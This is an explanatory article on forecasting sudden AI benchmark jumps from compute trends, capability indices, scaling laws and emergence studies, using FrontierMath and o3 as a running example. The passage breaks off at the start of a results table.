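# Forecasting Sudden Benchmark Jumps from Compute and Capability Trends

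## What a sudden benchmark jump is and what a forecaster can track

In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems. The best AI models could then solve about 2% of them. Less than two months later, when OpenAI announced its model o3, the top score rose to about 24%.

Scores on AI tests mostly climb over months or years, as developers build larger models and refine their methods. Occasionally there is a method-driven jump, in which a score rises sharply within weeks because a new way of training or running models has started to work. The AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who had made her own prediction a week before the o3 result appeared, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that FrontierMath "notoriously jumped". Forecasters would like to predict such jumps, but developers keep many of their methods private. Outsiders therefore have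 to rely on public information about the computing power that goes into models, the scores of existing models, and the sizes at which known techniques have begun to improve results.

### Scores, models and compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes problems that take specialists hours or days, written with the help of more than 60 mathematicians. A program checks the answers, and a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right. None of the six leading models tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

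A benchmark score measures a model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model information, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a harness that lets the model write and run Python code and use up to a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The model must submit an answer at 660,000 tokens. Costa (2026) points out in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* that changing the harness or token budget can change the score even if the model stays the same.

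The 24% score behind the o3 jump was OpenAI's own figure. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reported that the version of o3 released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it, though both the model version and the problem set had changed since December. OpenAI had also commissioned the 300 core problems and could see most of the solutions, an arrangement that Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained only after the announcement. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the problems. The size of the jump is therefore uncertain, but even 10% is five times what any model had scored in November 2024, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has since reported a score of 98% on Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark.

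Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The result is called a base model. Its pretraining loss is the average error of those predictions, so lower is better. Post-training covers all the training that follows, including reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. For example, DeepSeek made its model R1 by post-training its model V3.

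Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For an ordinary language model, a good estimate is six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of training tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the figure in Epoch AI's benchmark data. The training compute of leading models has grown by a factor of four to six a year since 2010, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

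A scaling law describes how pretraining loss falls along a smooth curve as a developer trains the same kind of model with more parameters, text and compute. Developers can therefore use small runs to predict the loss of a large one. Each tenfold increase in compute removes roughly the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss. A forecaster still needs a further step to convert predicted loss into a count of solved problems. Goldman (2024) recalls in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’* that in late 2024, only a month before o3, the industry was debating whether scaling laws had stopped holding.

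### Why a score leaps

The most ordinary explanation for a sudden jump is steady progress through the steep part of a benchmark's score curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that scores saturate quickly because any one benchmark covers only a limited range of difficulty. Suppose ability rises by equal steps and the score follows the usual S-shaped (logistic) curve. With steps of two units on that curve's natural scale, the score goes from 2% to 12%, then to 50%, 88% and 98%. The two middle steps look like breakthroughs in percentage terms, although ability rises by the same amount each time. On the same scale, the move from 2% to 24% is about one and a third steps. Whether that is a lot for six weeks depends on how fast ability had been rising beforehand, which a six-week-old benchmark could not show. A forecaster could have estimated that speed from scores on many other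 benchmarks, so input trends can in principle give warning of this sort of jump.

A leap can also come when models pass a known technique's viability threshold, the level of compute or model ability above which the technique starts to give useful results. Researchers may have described the technique years earlier and found that it did little on the models they had. A forecaster has a chance of predicting this kind of leap too, provided that someone has located the threshold, public figures show how close the leading models are to it, and a developer is trying the technique.

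A benchmark score can also jump because a developer finds a technique that nobody outside was tracking. Outsiders then learn of the method and the score on the same day, or learn only the score. Compute figures and earlier scores contain no sign of such a technique.

o3 is hard to place. On the day of the announcement OpenAI had not explained how the model worked, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) noted. The later system card from OpenAI attributes the abilities of the whole o-series to large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. Reinforcement learning was decades old by then. An earlier model in the series, o1-preview, was among the six that failed to pass 2% in November. That looks more like a known technique gaining strength than like a secret one, although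 outsiders had few details from which to work out where its threshold lay.

Steady progress alone is a poor explanation, because o3 also jumped on a very different test. Scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles, had taken four years to rise from 0% to 5%, and o3 scored 75.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*. That score is also weaker evidence than it appears, because OpenAI had trained the model on the benchmark's public training puzzles. A run that used 172 times as much compute to answer the puzzles reached 87.5%, so the result also depended on how the model was run.

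### What outsiders can see in late 2026

Compute has the longest record of the inputs a forecaster can follow. Epoch AI keeps a public database of more than 3,200 AI systems going back to 1950. The record is weakest for recent closed systems, where a forecaster most needs it. Costa looked for public estimates of training compute for 62 notable systems. All 35 open-weight systems, whose developers let anyone download the model, had one. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had none, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample. Costa selected the systems and did not attempt a census, but other evidence agrees. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, the size of the training data or the length of training for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. The average score on an index of developers' openness fell from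 58 to 40 in 2025, according to the report's chapter on responsible AI.

When a developer doesn't publish a model's training compute, analysts estimate it. If they know the chips and the training time, they multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time, and the share of peak speed that real runs achieve, which Epoch AI puts at around 30–50% for large runs. If they know neither the hardware nor the model's size, they may infer compute from benchmark scores by comparing the model with others whose compute they know. This last method is a reasonable stopgap for most purposes, but it is circular when the goal is to predict benchmark scores from compute.

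The errors are large enough to shift forecast dates substantially. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* grades its estimates as "Confident" (within a factor of 3), "Likely" (within 10) or "Speculative" (within 30). Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) uses a growth rate of 4.6 times a year for the largest training runs. At that rate, an error of a factor of 3 shifts a date by about nine months, a factor of 10 by about eighteen months, and a factor of 30 by more than two years, in either direction. Even a forecaster who knew a technique's exact threshold could be wrong by a year or more about when the leading models would reach it.

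Compute totals for a company are easier to track than compute for a single model. Since September 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has provided estimates of the computing capacity of five leading developers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that compute spending is growing about fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. These totals are only a loose guide to any one model, because most research compute goes to experiments and other work outside the final training run, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The compute used in the final run can even fall while ability rises. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that earlier GPT models were each roughly a hundred times larger than the last. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates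 that OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor.

Scores of existing models are more plentiful. Epoch AI publishes results on more than 40 benchmarks and combines many of them into a capability index, a single number for a model's general ability. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI in math* reported scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. These scores are for finished models, but a forecaster who wants to know whether a new kind of post-training will work needs to know what the base model could do before it. Outsiders can test that for open-weight families such as DeepSeek's, but seldom for closed models. Matching scores to compute is even harder. Costa found only seven systems with both a public compute estimate and a measured time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

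Known scale thresholds are the least documented of the three inputs. The clearest public example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science questions. In Epoch AI's data, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP do little better than chance on it, and above that level each tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 percentage points. But the compute needed for a given score can fall over time. GPT-4 scored 33% with roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, while DeepSeek-V2, released eleven months after that version of GPT-4, scored 42% with about a twentieth of the compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, notes the same pattern across newer models and adds that the trend omits many of the best ones, including o1, because they lack compute estimates. For techniques, a forecaster has to work out thresholds from published experiments.

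### Does compute set the date?

The approach rests on the hypothesis that methods tend to arrive when compute makes them workable, so a forecaster who can project compute can predict when they will arrive. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's economic effects, traces this idea back to I. J. Good, Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who expected large breakthroughs once computing power passed certain levels. It also quotes the computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods exploiting computation are the most effective in the end.

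Recent evidence gives the hypothesis some support. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gains in language models between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefit grows with scale. One is the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other is a better balance between model size and amount of training text. On this account, much of what looks like a stream of new ideas is a few ideas that help more as training compute grows. The result rests partly on extrapolation from smaller experiments, and it concerns how much a method helps once it exists, not when someone thinks of it.

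The rival view is that insight, data or effort determines when a jump happens, and that the necessary compute is usually available before the idea. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and adds up the compute used in the original papers. About half used no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. The experiments behind the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of what Meta later used to train Llama 3.1-405B. As an example of the role of data, the AI Index reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B gets results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, which the index credits to pruning and curating the training text.

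Barnett's count is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than it appears. It leaves out failed experiments, much of the later work of checking that an idea holds up at scale, and post-training, the stage that produced o3. Among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year, though researchers may have used more only because they had more. Most importantly, a method can take little compute to invent and still be useless until models are large, which is why the transformer is used as an example on both sides of the argument.

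It may therefore be better to defend a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which compute determines the earliest date a technique can work, and insight, data and effort determine how much later it does. This gives forecasters a lower bound on the date, which is useful only if the delay after it is short. Dates alone can't show how short the delay is, because companies that buy more chips also tend to hire more researchers and pay for more data. A cleaner test is to try newly successful techniques on old models. If a technique works on a model from several years earlier, with a budget from that time, then a lack of compute did not delay it.

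## Predicting scores from compute and a general capability index

The most direct way to forecast a benchmark score is to plot existing models' scores against their training compute and extend the trend line. The line for GPQA Diamond, the science test from the last section, rises about 12 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute above 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI finds a steeper line for MATH Level 5, the hardest questions in a collection of competition mathematics problems. It rises about 17 points per tenfold increase, but the scores scatter much more widely around it.

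Meta's Llama 3-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B show how much scores can vary between models trained with almost the same compute, 7.9 and 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. Llama 3-70B, released in April 2024, scored 22% on MATH Level 5. Qwen2.5-72B came out five months later and scored 58%. At 17 points per tenfold increase in compute, a 36-point gain would take about 130 times as much compute.

Newer models tend to score above the line because developers keep getting more ability out of each FLOP, for instance with better training text and better post-training. The slope also probably overstates the effect of compute, because later models are often larger as well as better made, and a regression on compute alone can't separate the two effects.

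The trend line is least useful when a new method arrives. In June 2024, the best GPQA Diamond score in Epoch AI's data was 56%, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, reaching 70% would take about 15 times as much. Compute for the largest training runs was growing 4.6-fold a year, so that increase would have taken about 21 months. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 70% in September, less than three months later.

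### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

A forecaster can also split the problem in two, first estimating a model's general ability and then converting that ability into a score on a particular benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this with one equation. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope, a, depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a is large and the score rises quickly once models reach that level. If they range from easy to very hard, a is small and the score rises slowly.

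The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs. They fit all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together so that the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones. Two models that never took the same test can be compared through other models that took both tests. The equation does not determine the units, because stretching the ability scale and flattening every slope to match would not change the predicted scores. The researchers therefore set the slope of one benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande, to 1 and its difficulty to 0. Epoch AI's public capability index uses the same method with a scale that is easier to read. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on that scale.

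The fit does not use dates or compute, but the abilities of the best models still rose roughly linearly, by about 0.55 of the original units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

A forecaster can use the equation to work out how sudden steady progress will look. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.3 per index point, going from 10% to 90% requires a(C − D) to rise by 2 × ln 9, or 4.39, which is 14.6 index points. Epoch AI estimates that the best models gained about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. The rise takes 22 months at the first rate and just under 12 at the second. The stretch from 30% to 70%, the part people notice, takes only four and a half months at the faster rate.

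New models also raise capability in discrete steps. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 seven weeks later. If the benchmark's difficulty lay midway between them, its top score would have risen from 38% to 62% with one release. That 24-point rise is slightly larger than the FrontierMath jump of December 2024. But a benchmark with WinoGrande's slope would take eight years to go from 10% to 90% at 0.55 units a year.

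A forecaster who knows a benchmark's difficulty and slope can roughly predict when its score will rise sharply, but both are hardest to estimate for a new benchmark that every model fails. Suppose the best model scores 2%. With a slope of 0.3, the 50% mark is 13 index points away, or about ten months at 15 points a year. With a slope of 0.15, it is 26 points away, or about 21 months. The 2% score fits both slopes equally well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* warns that its own difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably too high, because most models are still on the flat bottom of the curve.

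The fit is better where there is more data. The equation accounts for about 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and about 71% on those with more than 25. The prediction errors tend to vary by developer, since one number per model can't capture a company's decision to concentrate on code. Claude models do better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models do the reverse.

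### How much of the index comes from compute

The researchers added compute back in afterwards, with a second equation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the ability gained per unit of log compute, and b is the quality of the training methods. Estimates of k from three generations of Meta's Llama models averaged 0.168, on the assumption that models within a generation share the same training methods and differ mainly in scale.

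If the compute of leading models grows 4.6-fold a year, compute adds 0.168 × ln(4.6), or about 0.26 units a year. Better methods, measured by b, added about 0.30. The sum roughly matches the index's growth of 0.55 units a year, but this is not an independent check, because b is whatever growth compute leaves unexplained. The split between compute and methods is also uncertain, because the three Llama generations gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, which put compute's share between a third and a little over half.

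Even a perfect projection of compute therefore accounts for only part of the expected rise. Forecasting the rest means assuming that methods keep improving at their past average pace, about 7 points a year on the public index. A method-driven jump breaks that assumption, because a single release can bring a large part of a year's gain in b, or more.

The researchers started their test in September 2024 because it is the hardest starting point. That month, OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which are trained to write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Every model that advanced the frontier after that was a reasoning model, and a straight line drawn at the cutoff would have been slightly too low over the next year.

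That is a respectable result for the index, but a small error in the forecast index can cause a large error in the predicted score on one benchmark. Suppose the forecast of general ability is 5 index points too low, about four months of progress at the recent pace. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.3, a model predicted to score 10% would score 33%.

### Forecasting hard tasks from easy ones

A predecessor of the index required no new models or difficulty estimates. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on standard tests of knowledge, commonsense, mathematics and programming. A family is a set of models that share a training recipe but differ in size, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

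They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted mix of test scores that captures the most variation between models, then the mix that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first component was close to a general average and explained nearly 80% of the variation. The second emphasized mathematics and coding, and the third emphasized programming. Together the three explained about 97%.

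Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with an R² above 0.9, but the lines differed between families. A family trained on better text might need much less compute than another to reach a given level, though its models did about as well on other tasks as any model at that level. Scores on easy tests can therefore predict performance on other tasks better than compute does, because they already reflect how a model was trained.

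Ruan and colleagues tried this on four tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Earlier researchers had called these tasks emergent, meaning that scores stay near chance as models grow and then rise once the models pass some scale. For the word and Persian tasks, the team fitted its curves only to models trained with at most 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of the smallest Llama 2 model, and predicted the scores of larger ones. For the arithmetic tasks, they cut the limit to a quarter of that, because too many of the small models could already do them.

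The component scores predicted where the larger models' performance would rise sharply, and did so much more accurately than training compute did. The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them that September against 20 new models, including Llama 3.1-405B. With more models on the chart, a jump that had looked abrupt across five widely spaced model sizes became a steep but smooth S-curve.

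The same approach predicted GPT-4's scores on two tests of agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, from weaker models and ordinary benchmarks.

This is good evidence that emergent scores are more predictable than they seem. But the method predicts an existing model's unknown scores from its known ones. Ruan and colleagues needed GPT-4's scores on other tests to predict its score as an agent. Forecasting an untrained model still requires predicting its component scores from compute or release date, and a new model family with an unknown training recipe may not follow the trend of any earlier family.

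### Six routes to a forecast

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that last step works. It compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Each started from either training compute or release date and predicted the score directly, through the first principal component, or through the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

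They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by date into four groups, fitted each method to the earliest group, and predicted the next group's scores. They then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The table gives the typical error, in percentage points, for the best models of each period.

| Route to the score | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
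|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Release date predicted scores better than compute on both two-step routes. This should not be very surprising, because the date reflects both compute growth and better methods, while compute reflects only the first. But this advantage holds only for frontier models. When Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models, including the many small and weak ones that companies release every month, release date was the worst of the four predictors they compared, which included compute.

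Even the best method was off by 8 points on average, and the forecasts covered only a short period, in some cases two months. Each group also included very few frontier models. An error of that size is fine for following a trend, but it could hide a moderate jump or produce a false one.

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three agent benchmarks, using release date and Elo because both are public for nearly all leading models. Their forecasts depend heavily on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or a better harness to get a model to show the ability it already has. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness and 62% with the best public one. That 29-point gap is more than three times the typical error of their best method.

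For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues predicted a score on SWE-bench Verified of about 55% with low elicitation and about 85% with high elicitation (54% and 87% in the abstract). Anthropic reported about 81% for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which was among the best results at the turn of the year. The high-elicitation forecast was a few points too high, well within the method's usual error. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecasts would be too low, because they fitted almost all their curves to models that predated reasoning models.

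The low forecast is harder to judge because it applies to models in one harness with a limit of 50 messages. A fair check would have to run the newer models under the same limit.

It is encouraging that a forecast made eleven months ahead was nearly right, but it covered only one benchmark, and a score near the top of its curve leaves little room for error. The uncertainty was much larger where models still had far to go. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the forecast date for matching human experts was December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033.

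### The best score that a given amount of compute allows

Most of these methods describe a typical model, or the best model on a given date. A forecaster may instead want to know how high a base model of a given size can score after post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing sets of scores and 2,400 open-weight models they tested themselves.

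Each benchmark has a boundary that 98% of post-trained models with a given pretraining compute should score at or below. The boundary uses the 98th percentile rather than the single best score because freak results are common. It is an S-curve in the logarithm of compute. The fitting procedure penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as a score the same distance below it, which places the curve near the top of the scores.

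At 10^24 FLOP of pretraining, the boundary is 83% on the instruction-following test IFEval, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA. Models with good post-training have reached these scores with that much pretraining, so the scores are more useful for planning than the average.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the boundary changed over time. They divided the models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary on one period and tested it on the next. On four of the six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and general reasoning, the share of new models under the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The old boundaries still held for most tasks when the researchers tested newer models, released up to March 2026.

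The main exception was mathematics, where the boundary on MATH Level 5 kept rising, mostly among the models with the most compute. In a separate analysis by number of parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the boundary for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Some of both increases probably comes from training small models on more text, which raises compute without changing model size, but this can hardly explain all of the rise from 3% to 94%.

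The boundary is thus stable on the benchmarks where scores didn't jump much and unstable on the one where they did, which is nearly the opposite of what forecasting jumps requires. Averaged over the benchmarks, the boundary's calibration error on later models was 2.2%, only modestly better than the 3.6% for a flat line that ignores compute.

Base models already score close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. Post-training therefore adds little on tests like MMLU-Pro and a great deal on tests like MATH Level 5 and IFEval, so a forecaster who expects a new post-training method should look for jumps on the latter.

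### When a new method moves the curve

These tools fit a curve to models made with known methods, so they can all fail when a new method shifts the whole curve. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are an unusually clean example because they share pretraining and came out less than four weeks apart. On Epoch AI's index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7.

A forecast based on pretraining compute would have predicted no change in the capability index. A forecast based on elapsed time, at the old rate of 8 points a year, would have predicted a gain of about half a point. The actual difference was 6.6 points, almost as much as better methods had been adding in a year. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.3 and a difficulty midway between the two models, that difference raises the score from 27% to 73%.

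Defenders of trend forecasting can correctly reply that past trends already include the effects of past inventions. This is why the index forecast from September 2024 did not fail badly. The effects of several new methods average out over a year or two, but not over the few weeks in which a sudden jump, by definition, happens.

Forecasters can also refit the curve once it moves, as Zhang and colleagues recommend. They note that a new recipe would show up as too many models above the old boundary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested how quickly the index could be used to detect a change, using simulated data in which the rate of progress suddenly doubled. With moderate noise, the method detected the change within two or three months, but it also raised false alarms in 38% of the simulations in which nothing had changed. An alarm is a useful prompt to look closer, but it comes only after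 the first jump has happened.

### How big is a jump?

Comparing the sizes of two jumps raises a deeper problem. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no scale of AI ability has equal units, unlike the Celsius scale, on which each degree is the same amount of warming. A higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better it is.

Which score gains count as equal steps on the index depends on the S-curve used, and Lewis points out that other curves of a similar shape can fit benchmark data just as well. In percentage points, the FrontierMath jump from 2% to 24% is as large as a rise from 40% to 62%. On the logistic curve that Epoch AI uses, it is about 3.1 times as large, and on a curve based on the normal distribution, another standard choice, it is 2.4 times as large.

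Switching to a different measure changes the apparent size of a jump even more. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes and that Claude Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of 719 minutes. That gain of 426 minutes was larger than the total gain from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On Epoch AI's index, the same update was a gain of 5 points, about a fifth of the distance between the original GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

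Lewis thinks the exact shape of the curve matters fairly little, since ranking the models and ignoring the gaps between them gives similar results. The larger worry is that people design benchmarks to tell current models apart. Benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, on average, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which the new models are good at. Some of the apparent speed-up in 2024 could therefore come from a change in the tests, though Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive. The fitted equation can in principle separate faster improvement in models from steeper benchmarks, but only on the assumption that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape.

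The objection is strong against claims that progress has doubled in speed or that one release was twice as big a leap as another, but weaker against a forecast of a particular score. To predict next year's score on SWE-bench Verified, a forecaster needs a scale on which past progress was close enough to linear to extrapolate, even if its units don't represent equal amounts of true ability. Backtests can show which scales have met this condition. The forecaster should state the prediction as a score on a named benchmark, with a fixed harness and a date, so that whether it proves correct doesn't depend on the choice of scale.

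## Predicting when a capability will appear, using models that still lack it

The methods so far need some models that have begun to succeed at a task. When every existing model scores at chance (25% on a four-option test, close to zero on open questions), the scores form a flat line, and extending it predicts no improvement. A forecaster then has to use models that fail the task to estimate how much better a model must be to start succeeding.

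### Abilities and techniques that need scale

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) made this problem prominent. It lists dozens of emergent abilities, which smaller models lack and larger ones have. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did far better.

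Techniques can also be emergent, in that they help only models above a certain scale. In chain-of-thought prompting, the prompt includes a few worked solutions so that the model writes out its own steps. Wei and colleagues report that this beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with at least about 10^23 FLOP, or roughly 100 billion parameters. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) reports that smaller models wrote "fluent but illogical" chains and did worse than with ordinary prompts. Someone who had tested the technique only on small models would have had good reason to drop it.

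The threshold also depends on the task. Fine-tuning a model to write its intermediate steps on a "scratchpad", a method similar to chain-of-thought prompting, began to help with eight-digit addition at about 9 × 10^19 FLOP. Chain-of-thought prompting took more than a thousand times as much compute to begin helping with math word problems.

Researchers can mistake a failure at one scale for evidence that a new method is needed. With one example in its prompt, GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about eight times GPT-3's compute. In all these cases, researchers found the threshold by training a model that was already past it.

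### How much of the threshold comes from the scoring rule

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the sudden rises come mainly from how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has L tokens, the model gets each one right with probability p, and only a perfect answer counts. If the errors are independent, then

accuracy ≈ p^L

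For a five-token answer, raising the probability p of getting each token right from 50% to 70% to 90% raises accuracy on the whole answer from 3% to 17% to 59%. The second increase in p is the same size as the first but raises accuracy three times as much, so steady improvement can seem like a sudden jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice grade. When they rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by counting wrong tokens, performance improved smoothly with model size. With many more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance under the original rule.

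This helps forecasters, because p starts to rise long before accuracy does, but it isn't enough for a forecast. Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on the correct answers for six emergent tasks improved while the scores were still flat, but they couldn't use it to predict where the scores would start to rise sharply.

Some thresholds also remain when the scoring rule changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them at regular points during training on 12 benchmarks. Scores on eight benchmarks improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar exam in Chinese), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K (math word problems). On these, all three models stayed at chance until pretraining loss fell to about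 2.2 nats, which means that the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 11% on (geometric) average.

For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues also tracked a continuous measure, the probability that the model gave to the correct option. It stayed flat until the same threshold. The Brier score, a squared error of the predicted probabilities, improved earlier, but only toward 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. The models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning the right ones. This may also explain some of the smooth curves that Schaeffer and colleagues obtained when they switched to the Brier score.

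*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that small models trained to do addition, differing only in their random starting values, split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. The split remained under a continuous measure.

The scoring rule explains the sudden jumps in arithmetic well, but explains those on multiple-choice exams rather poorly. Forecasters often can't switch to a rule that gives partial credit. FrontierMath, for example, gives no credit for a nearly correct answer, and most people who need a problem solved also need the answer to be correct.

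### Moving the take-off point with fine-tuning

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for predicting when a capability will appear, using models that still perform at chance. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task can lift it above chance at a higher pretraining loss, so a weaker model is enough. The more examples researchers use, the weaker the model can be. They can therefore measure how the loss at which models rise above chance changes as they use fewer examples, then extrapolate to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt.

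For GSM8K, the team used eight checkpoints saved during the training of OpenLLaMA's 3-billion-parameter model, an open reproduction of Meta's Llama. Checkpoints can stand in for separate models because models with the same pretraining loss perform about equally well, whatever their size. The team fine-tuned each checkpoint on the full GSM8K training set and on two random subsets at each of six smaller sizes, down to 1/32 of the full set, for 13 runs per checkpoint and 104 in total.

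They described the scores with a flat line that bends upward at one point:

Perf = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

Perf is the score, L is the checkpoint's pretraining loss, and B is the score from random guessing. The score stays at B until L falls below E, the take-off point, and then rises with a steepness set by A.

A second equation, which they call an emergence law, describes how fine-tuning moves the take-off point:

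E(D) = k × log(D)^α + C

D is the number of fine-tuning examples. The constants k and α determine how quickly the take-off point moves as D grows, and C is what the take-off point would be with a single example, since log(1) is zero.

The team substituted the second equation into the first and fitted all five constants to the scores at once. It gave more weight to runs with few examples, because these are closest to the case of interest. An optional extra term accounts for tricks that a model learns in fine-tuning, such as always giving the most common answer, which scores 2.6% on GSM8K.

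The last step is to set D to the number of examples in the prompt, which is six for GSM8K. The equation then gives a take-off point of 2.006 nats. The researchers found the true value, 1.984 nats, by adding the scores of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA models, which they had kept out of the fit.

### How accurate the forecasts were, and how early

Snell and colleagues repeated this for MMLU, CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical). The predictions and intervals in the table come from fits to all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints, while the true take-off points come from the prompted scores of all three model sizes. To measure the lead in compute, they removed the later checkpoints and checked how early the method still worked. The last column converts that lead into time, again assuming compute grows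 4.6-fold a year.

| Task | Predicted take-off (nats) | 90% interval | True take-off | Lead in compute | Lead in months |
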